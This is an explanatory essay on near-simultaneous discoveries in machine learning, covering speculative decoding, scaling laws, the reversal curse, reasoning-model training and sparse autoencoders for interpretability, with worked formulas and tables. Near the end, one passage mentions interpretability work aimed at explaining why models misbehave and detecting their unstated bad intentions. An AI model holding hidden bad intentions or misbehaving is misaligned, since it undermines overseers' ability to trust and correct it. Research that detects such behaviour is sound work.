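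The timing is weaker evidence of independence here than for flow matching. The method works on existing models without retraining, so two months would have been enough to copy it, and both groups worked for Google or its sister company. The case for independence therefore depends mainly on the groups' statements. The idea of drafting and checking was also already public. *Speculative Decoding* (2022), first posted that March, had paired a drafting model with a verification step for tasks such as translation. The two later groups had in common the accept-or-reject rule that preserves the large model's probabilities when it samples at random.

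The names have merged here too. The survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) lists the method as "SpS", short for DeepMind's name for it, but cites Leviathan and colleagues. Later work has mainly improved the drafting. In one of the survey's tests, the original method sped up inference by 1.79 times, compared with 2.81 times for EAGLE, which drafts from the large model's own activations. New variants, including *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, were still appearing in 2026.

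### Does a shared obstacle explain the duplicates?

An obvious explanation is that each group faced a known obstacle with few workable solutions. The first half of this explanation clearly fits. Backpropagation could not pass through random sampling, the reparameterization trick that got around this did not work for categorical variables, simulation made flows computationally demanding, and language models generated text slowly, one token at a time. The papers describe these obstacles in similar terms and often cite the same failed remedies.

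The second half fits some cases better than others. In speculative decoding, the solution is nearly forced. An exact method can't keep a drafted token more often than the small model drafts it or the large model would choose it, so its overall acceptance rate can't exceed $\sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$. The accept-or-reject rule reaches that limit. For a Gaussian, $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ is the standard way to write a random draw, and researchers only had to see that it solved their problem. With flows, the groups agreed on the loss but chose different families of paths.

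Gumbel-softmax fits worst, because other solutions also worked. Kočiský and colleagues had already put Gaussian noise through a softmax in 2016. Maddison and colleagues tested a similar alternative, and it did only slightly worse than their own method (an error of 88.7 versus 86.7 on handwritten digits, for variables with four categories). An improved score function estimator beat their method on some simpler networks. The two groups that proposed Gumbel-softmax probably chose Gumbel noise because a well-known trick already used it to sample categories exactly.

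A shared obstacle doesn't explain the timing either. For four years, continuous flows had needed a lot of compute to train, and the mathematics behind the Gaussian trick was half a century old. Recent successes seem to have prompted at least two of the cases. The reparameterisation trick made a version for categorical variables an obvious next step, and diffusion models provided a way to train on one example at a time. Conference deadlines may also have shortened the gaps between papers, because groups that finish months apart can post their work around the same deadline. The Gumbel-softmax and Concrete papers went to the same conference, as did the three flow papers.

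These four cases were included only because duplication happened, so they can't show how often such obstacles lead to duplicates. No simple rule holds, since the running softmax took years to be applied to attention even though the obstacle was widely shared and the solution was short. One difference is that flow researchers already had diffusion models as proof that training without simulation was possible.

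## Were scaling laws and other measured regularities found independently?

Two groups that correctly measure the same property of trained networks should get the same answer, so matching numbers are poor evidence that one copied the other. It is more informative to ask whether each group came up with the question, and the formula fitted to the results, on its own.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law describes how a network's loss falls as one trains a larger network or uses more data. The usual form is a power law plus a constant:

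$$L(x) = E + \frac{A}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of weights or training examples, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $x$ gets. For language models $E is well above zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Multiplying $x$ by ten divides the loss above $E$ by $10^{\alpha}$.

With $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the formula has a term for each:

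$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists fitted constants for one family of language models: $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

| Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
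| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the last model costs a hundred times as much to train as the first.

### Who measured the curve

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to choose which of several networks to train for three weeks. In *Learning Curves*, they modelled test error as a constant plus a power law in the number of training examples. They trained a new digit-reading network on up to 12,000 images and extrapolated its error to 60,000. The predicted error was less than half that of their existing network, and the full training run agreed well with the prediction.

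Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of GPU time. For a translation model of fixed size, they fitted the same formula as Cortes and colleagues. They don't cite the Cortes paper, so they probably rediscovered the formula 24 years later. But both groups cite a 1992 paper on the statistical physics of learning, and Hestness and colleagues were explicitly testing a theoretical prediction. They found that error did follow power laws, but with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most of the theory predicted 0.5 or 1.

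Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) knew of the Baidu work. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, they varied model size and data together on six image datasets and three text datasets. Their formula is the two-term sum above, plus an adjustment for models too small to do better than guessing. They fitted it to ImageNet models with at most a sixteenth of the weights and an eighth of the data, and predicted the errors of larger configurations to within 4.5% on average.

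Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that made scaling laws famous. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Their fits included no constant term, although they acknowledged that the curves must eventually level off. They cite Hestness and colleagues, and report in a footnote that the Rosenfeld paper, with similar predictions, appeared after they had completed their own work. By that account, the OpenAI group found the joint dependence of loss on model size and data before it learned of Rosenfeld's work, so the discovery was concurrent.

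OpenAI did not find the power law itself independently. Hestness and colleagues had already cited a 2016 speech recognition paper as showing power-law gains from more data, and that paper's first author, Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the OpenAI paper.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the same two-term formula as Rosenfeld and colleagues, whom they don't cite. They derived it from a standard way of splitting a model's error into parts. This looks like another rediscovery, though a less convincing one, because the OpenAI paper they were explicitly revising discusses Rosenfeld's work.

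| Study | What it varied | Largest scale | Earlier measurements it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes, 1993 | Data | 60,000 images | None of these |
| Hestness, 2017 | Data, with model size adjusted to fit | 193 million weights | Not Cortes |
| Rosenfeld, 2019 | Data and model size | 41 million weights, 100 million words | Hestness |
| Kaplan, 2020 | Data, model size and compute | 1.5 billion weights, 23 billion tokens | Hestness and Rosenfeld |
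| Hoffmann, 2022 | Data and model size | 16 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | Kaplan |

### How to divide a compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already posed this problem in 2019, as an example of what their formula could do. In the notation used here, the cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

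$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, making the model 1% larger reduces the loss as much as adding 1% more data. The first model in the table of losses is close to this point, with 0.124 on the left side of the condition and 0.130 on the right. Combining the condition with $C = 6ND$ gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, the formula Hoffmann and colleagues also used.

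So the algebra was repeated too, and the new part each time was the measured exponent for large language models. The two laboratories got different values. Kaplan and colleagues found $N \propto C^{0.73}$, so with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so both size and data should grow roughly threefold.

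*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Kaplan's advice to put most additional compute into model size seems to contradict Kaplan's own exponents, since loss fell faster with data than with size. The advice came from a separate formula for training runs that stop early. In that formula, one part of the loss shrinks with the number of training steps to the power 0.76, ten times the exponent for size, so a much larger model needs only a few extra steps.

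The difference affected how well labs used their training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but gave it 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

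Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Researchers are still revising the formula. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Kaplan's version explained an average of 50% of the variation at token-to-weight ratios unlike those used for fitting, compared with 78% for Hoffmann's. On one large collection of training runs, a new law in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of Hoffmann's error when extrapolating to larger models, but almost the same error on the most distant extrapolations.

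### Two explanations of the conflict in June 2024

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. (The learning rate is the size of each training step, and developers usually reduce it gradually towards the end of a run.) More than two years later, two groups tested this explanation in the same month and both rejected it.

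Pearce and Song started from a difference in counting. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. Pearce and Song estimate the total as

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491 \, N^{1/3}$$

where $N$ excludes the embedding. A model with a billion other weights has about 47 million embedding weights, which hardly matter. But a model with a million others has 4.7 million, so Kaplan's method ignores more than four fifths of it. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula as the truth, simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used, and counted weights in Kaplan's way. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used.

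One of those sets of constants came from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, April 2024), which partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data to recheck the fit. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million weights. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embedding weights.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced Kaplan's experiment with models of up to 901 million weights and changed one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

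| Training setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.497 |

The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the small models should have trained on in total. These models had to train for too long to get past it, which made them look worse than they were.

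The two explanations overlap on the counting error, since the last layer is about as large as the embedding and Kaplan's team ignored both for the same reason. But Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole conflict to counting at small scale, while Porian and colleagues attribute well under half of it to counting.

The two teams disagree partly because they started from different figures. Porian and colleagues explain Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 that his team got after correcting for an inefficient batch size (the amount of data processed per training step). That difference doesn't settle the role of the warm-up, on which Porian and colleagues have the better evidence. They changed the warm-up directly and used about a thousand times as much compute, whereas Pearce and Song's simulation could not detect a warm-up effect because it assumed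 Hoffmann's formula throughout. Pearce and Song did, however, find the largest single cause almost entirely from published numbers.

Each group calls the other's work concurrent. Copying is very unlikely, because the methods have little in common and Porian's team could hardly have planned and run its experiments within the month. Both groups started from the same public contradiction, so this is a concurrent discovery with a common source, but only for the counting error and the finding that the learning-rate schedule did not cause the contradiction.

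### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned that A is B often can't answer who or what B is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* in September 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, some with a person's name first and some with the description first. When the question followed the training order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was approximately zero.

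They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This test is less conclusive because the web may contain more sentences in one order than the other, an explanation that the invented facts rule out.

Within a week of Berglund's paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li posted *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. They had trained models from scratch on artificial biographies and found that a model that could give a person's details from the name could almost never give the name from the details. Fine-tuning on reversed questions didn't help with people whose biographies had always put the name first. A few days is far too short to have trained these models in response to Berglund.

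Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic had published related evidence in August, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated how much each training passage affected a model's probability of completing a sentence in a given way. Passages containing the two key phrases in the same order had a strong influence, but reversing the order reduced it to nearly zero. This is the same regularity, observed in the effects of training data. Berglund's paper appeared six weeks later, which would have been long enough to run a fine-tuning experiment, so the dates alone can't establish that the two findings were independent.

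The finding has held up for standard next-token training, because training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but does not directly raise the probability of A after B. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on text with its words or phrases in reverse order (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). The problem is therefore a limit of one way of training on facts, and developers can work around it.

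### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Three papers at the end of 2022 described this in-context learning as a form of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains the weights.

The connection is easiest to see in linear regression. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and a simple model predicts $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error gives

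$$w = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad wx = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i \, (x_i \cdot x)$$

The second formula is attention without the softmax, with $x_i$ as keys, $y_i$ as values and the new input $x$ as the query. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size $\eta$ of 0.4 and a new input of 3, the attention layer computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correct for the rule $y = 2x$.

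Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They also trained single attention layers on random regression problems and found that the layers' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had posted *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* about two weeks earlier. They proved that transformers can either run gradient descent on the regression problem or solve it exactly, and found that trained models behaved like different algorithms depending on their depth and the noise in the data. Damai Dai and colleagues posted *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* within a week after von Oswald's paper, comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning in real language models on six classification tasks.

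The first two papers share a mechanism, and both start from the work of Shivam Garg and colleagues, who showed in August 2022 that small transformers could learn linear functions from examples in the prompt. That result raised the obvious question of how they did it. Dai's group drew instead on the equivalence between attention without softmax and stored weight updates, which fast-weight researchers had already worked out. Its paper shares the slogan and some of the algebra with the first two, but its evidence is about a different kind of model.

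Later work has weakened that evidence the most. In 2023 Gilad Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on similar comparisons with gradient descent. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning in a real language model depended on the order of the examples in ways that gradient descent did not.

The result is much better supported for the simple regression models. In the summer of 2023, three groups, led by Kwangjun Ahn, Ruiqi Zhang and Arvind Mahankali, published closely related proofs about what a single layer of attention without softmax learns from such problems. Under suitable conditions, the best such layer performs one step of gradient descent, sometimes with a rescaled gradient. All three groups built on the duplicated result of 2022, which had appeared about six months earlier.

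### Longer reasoning from checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. It published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the method.

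On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both released reasoning models like o1, with technical reports, a month before they published similar attention designs. Both companies rewarded their models mainly for correct final answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. Neither needed a second network to judge each reasoning step or a search through possible next steps, though many researchers had guessed that o1 relied on such methods.

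The training rules are also close. Each samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$. DeepSeek's rule also divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards:

$$\text{DeepSeek: } \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{Moonshot: } r_i - \bar{r}$$

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, Moonshot's rule gives that answer 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, while DeepSeek's gives 1.73 and −0.58. The two rules use the same mechanism but differ in details, including how they keep the model from changing too quickly.

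DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without any examples of reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew much longer even though DeepSeek didn't reward length. Moonshot first fine-tuned its model on a small set of worked solutions, so its report has no counterpart to the R1-Zero experiment.

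Neither company could have copied the other's report, but both had o1 as a source. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which would make R1 a duplicate of work that OpenAI had kept secret. His testimony is unusually good evidence because it comes from the company with the earlier claim, but outsiders can't check how similar the methods are.

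Training on checkable answers has since become standard, but the growth in answer length was partly an artefact of DeepSeek's formula. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the formula penalised each token of a wrong answer less if the answer was long, which encouraged long wrong answers. Correcting this made answers shorter without reducing accuracy.

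### Do measurements get duplicated once the models exist?

The reversal curse shows that access to suitable models is not enough for duplicate discoveries to appear soon afterwards. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and customers could fine-tune it from 2021, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed only small models that many groups could have trained years earlier. Yet nobody seems to have published a systematic test until 2023, when two groups did so within a week of each other.

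In-context learning was also famous from 2020, and the regression experiments took little compute. The three papers came only after Garg and colleagues had turned a vague puzzle into a small, precise one. The question in the scaling dispute was precise from the start, and most of what Pearce and Song needed had been public since 2022, but the answer took another two years. A precise question evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee that duplicates will follow quickly.

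Model quality probably mattered more for the reasoning results. When DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero procedure to a smaller open model with 32 billion weights, the model scored only 47.0% on AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when it was trained on R1's written solutions. The method might therefore have produced discouraging results on the weaker models available a few years earlier. By late 2024 several companies had strong enough models, and they knew from o1 that the effort would be worthwhile.

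Hoffmann's measurement could not be made with existing models. It required hundreds of new training runs, which only a few companies could afford in 2022. No concurrent measurement is known, although a company that found the same exponent would have had good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

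## How did several groups come to use sparse dictionary learning for interpretability?

Studying a trained network one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron is the unit that computes a single activation, and researchers call neurons that respond in this way polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

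In autumn 2023, two groups showed 19 days apart that a sparse autoencoder (a small extra network) can break a language model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. A layer with 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If the network gives each feature one of these directions, every neuron helps represent many features. The features interfere with each other, but only slightly as long as few are active at once. Anthropic researchers demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September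 2022.

For example, a layer with two activations could represent three features by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, with French at (1, 0), legal text at (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code at (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation then changes with all three features, so nobody could interpret it on its own.

If the hypothesis is right, each list of activations is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. Finding such a set is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately, by learning a table $M$ whose rows are the directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the coefficients $c$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the loss are

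$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Suppose $M$ already contains the three directions above, $b$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Active features | $x$ | $Mx$ | $c$ | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
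| French, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| French and legal, at strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, they interfere with each other, and the autoencoder recovers each at only half its true strength.

The penalty matters because many combinations of features produce the same activations. The coefficients (3, 1, 1) also reconstruct (2, 0) exactly, but their penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.2, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the combination with a single feature. No one specifies the features in advance, so after training, people or another language model have to look at the texts that activate each feature and describe what those texts have in common.

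### From the visual cortex to language models

Sparse dictionary learning came to interpretability from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes and got a dictionary of short edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the method to the activations of a language model. Since Olshausen worked on both studies, this was a transfer of the method rather than a rediscovery.

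Most of the later work responded to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had listed dictionary learning as one of three possible remedies. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture tested the simplest version they could think of. They generated artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

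This surprised them slightly, since an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct activations well without finding the features that generated them. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial ones that they needed more experiments, but they published so that others could build on the method in parallel.

Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published on 4 October. Both groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models and found features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but they studied different activations and worked at very different scales.

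| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two existing open models | A one-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, the running list for each token that every layer adds to | The 512 neurons of the layer after attention |
| Examples used to train the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
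| Dictionary size, relative to the number of activations | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |
| Weights | One table for both reading and reconstructing | Two separate tables and an extra bias |
| Main evidence | Automated scores, edits to the model's activations, case studies | Detailed study of individual features, ratings of many more |

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from passages that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, the features scored well above single activations, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in the early layers, but barely above them in the last.

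They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as expected. But the dictionaries missed a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

Cunningham's method worked poorly on the kind of layer that Anthropic studied. Many features there never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Bricken and colleagues solved this by periodically resetting inactive features to match examples that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They also found that training on more data made the features look sharper. Their paper added these practical methods as well as a second demonstration, though on a much simpler language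 model.

### How much did the groups know of each other?

The autoencoder itself was not a concurrent discovery in 2023, because Conjecture had published it nine months earlier. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is a follow-up to Conjecture's report, which they say motivated their work, and Sharkey co-authored both.

It is less clear how much the Conjecture report influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's, and Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of the report in 2022. But Anthropic had suggested dictionary learning before the report, and its researchers tried several classic algorithms before settling on the autoencoder. They credit the outside groups with investigating dictionary learning independently in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, thought that both his team and Anthropic's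 had followed Conjecture's lead, but he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

Both groups found that the method works on real language models. Huben believed that both had been pleasantly surprised to find the other working along similar lines. They were in contact by the time Anthropic published. In the version of its preprint posted that day, Cunningham's group thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for feedback on earlier drafts. But Anthropic could hardly have trained 90 dictionaries and analysed them at such length in the 19 days after the first preprint. The finding is therefore a concurrent discovery with a common source, although at least one group learned of the other's work late in its own.

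### Two nested autoencoders in one week

Larger dictionaries should describe a model in more detail, but they also lose general features. Suppose one feature responds to female words and another to the name "Lily". Because "Lily" is always a female word, the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by building "female" into the Lily feature and turning off the general feature for that name. The general feature then responds to all female words except "Lily". David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in September 2024 and called it feature absorption.

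In December 2024 Noa Nabeshima posted a solution called the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda posted the same design under the same name. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

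$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \text{sparsity term}$$

To see why this prevents absorption, suppose "female" has the direction (1, 0) and the rest of what is specific to "Lily" has the direction (0, 1), so the activations for "Lily" are (1, 1). The autoencoder can use both features at strength 1, or a single merged feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the losses are as follows.

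| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Error with only the general "female" feature | 1 | 2 |
| Nested loss | 1.20 | 2.14 |

The ordinary loss favours the merged feature, while the nested loss favours keeping the general feature active on "Lily".

Nabeshima chose the sizes at random for each training batch and tested the design on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Bussmann's team used five fixed sizes, from 2,304 to 36,864 features, and tested the design on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. On a test involving the first letters of words, their largest ordinary autoencoder had an absorption rate of about 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the nested one.

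A change this small could be copied within a week, so the best evidence of independence is Bussmann's reply to Nabeshima's post. In it, Bussmann announced very similar work for the following week and already reported that the nested design greatly reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B. The shared name doesn't suggest copying, because both groups took it from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), a method for training lists of numbers that stay useful when only the first part is kept. Both groups also drew on Chanin's work. Together, these sources gave them a clearly described problem, a public test for it and a suitable technique from a neighbouring field.

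The two groups then wrote a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which covers both random and fixed sizes for the nested dictionaries. The two first authors tossed a coin to decide the order of their names. The nested design reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but it was better at removing a chosen concept without disturbing others.

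*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2025) described a similar autoencoder, also called *Matryoshka*, for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. This autoencoder nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary. It reconstructs each input from its few strongest features, then from progressively more of them, and adds up the errors. Any feature can be among the strongest on a given input, so no part of the dictionary has to hold the general concepts.

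The first version of the CLIP paper cites both December posts and describes them as independent, concurrent work. Two months was long enough to borrow the idea, and the paper includes no dated record from before December. But someone copying the posts would probably have nested the dictionary, since that was the posts' main idea. The two designs use a similar mechanism with different mathematics and were plausibly developed independently.

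### How useful are sparse autoencoders?

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites uses such as filtering training data, removing knowledge from models, retrieving documents and steering models towards refusing requests. It also cites theoretical work on the method's limits.

One objection is that larger dictionaries don't reliably capture more concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite a result that only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice the size represented new concepts, while the rest were variants of features in the smaller one. They also note that larger autoencoders often do worse on practical tests despite having lower training loss. The nested design reduces these problems, which suggests that at least some of them come from the training objective.

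A more basic objection is that an autoencoder can find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions.

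A likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure, some of which passes through an untrained network. A good match between a feature and its description is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature. This concern applies more to the automated scores in Cunningham's paper than to its apostrophe experiment, which changed the model's predictions in a specific way the researchers could check. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

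Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully explaining models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as explaining why a model misbehaved or detecting its unstated bad intentions. One reason is that there are more incidents to investigate, so the change doesn't by itself show that the team has lost confidence in dictionary learning.

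### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups have meanwhile argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output, without first training a dictionary.

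The argument reached a much wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence, including the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to cat faces and cars. Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version.

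Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many of the remaining oddities come from a neuron's job expanding during training. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

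These figures are far higher than earlier ones. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but a looser standard could too. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out in 2023. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron, and its text is always about one of four equally common topics, each with its own next word. If the neuron fires for one topic, the model predicts that topic's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two topics,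 the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes topics, even though the model isn't packing extra features into its activations.

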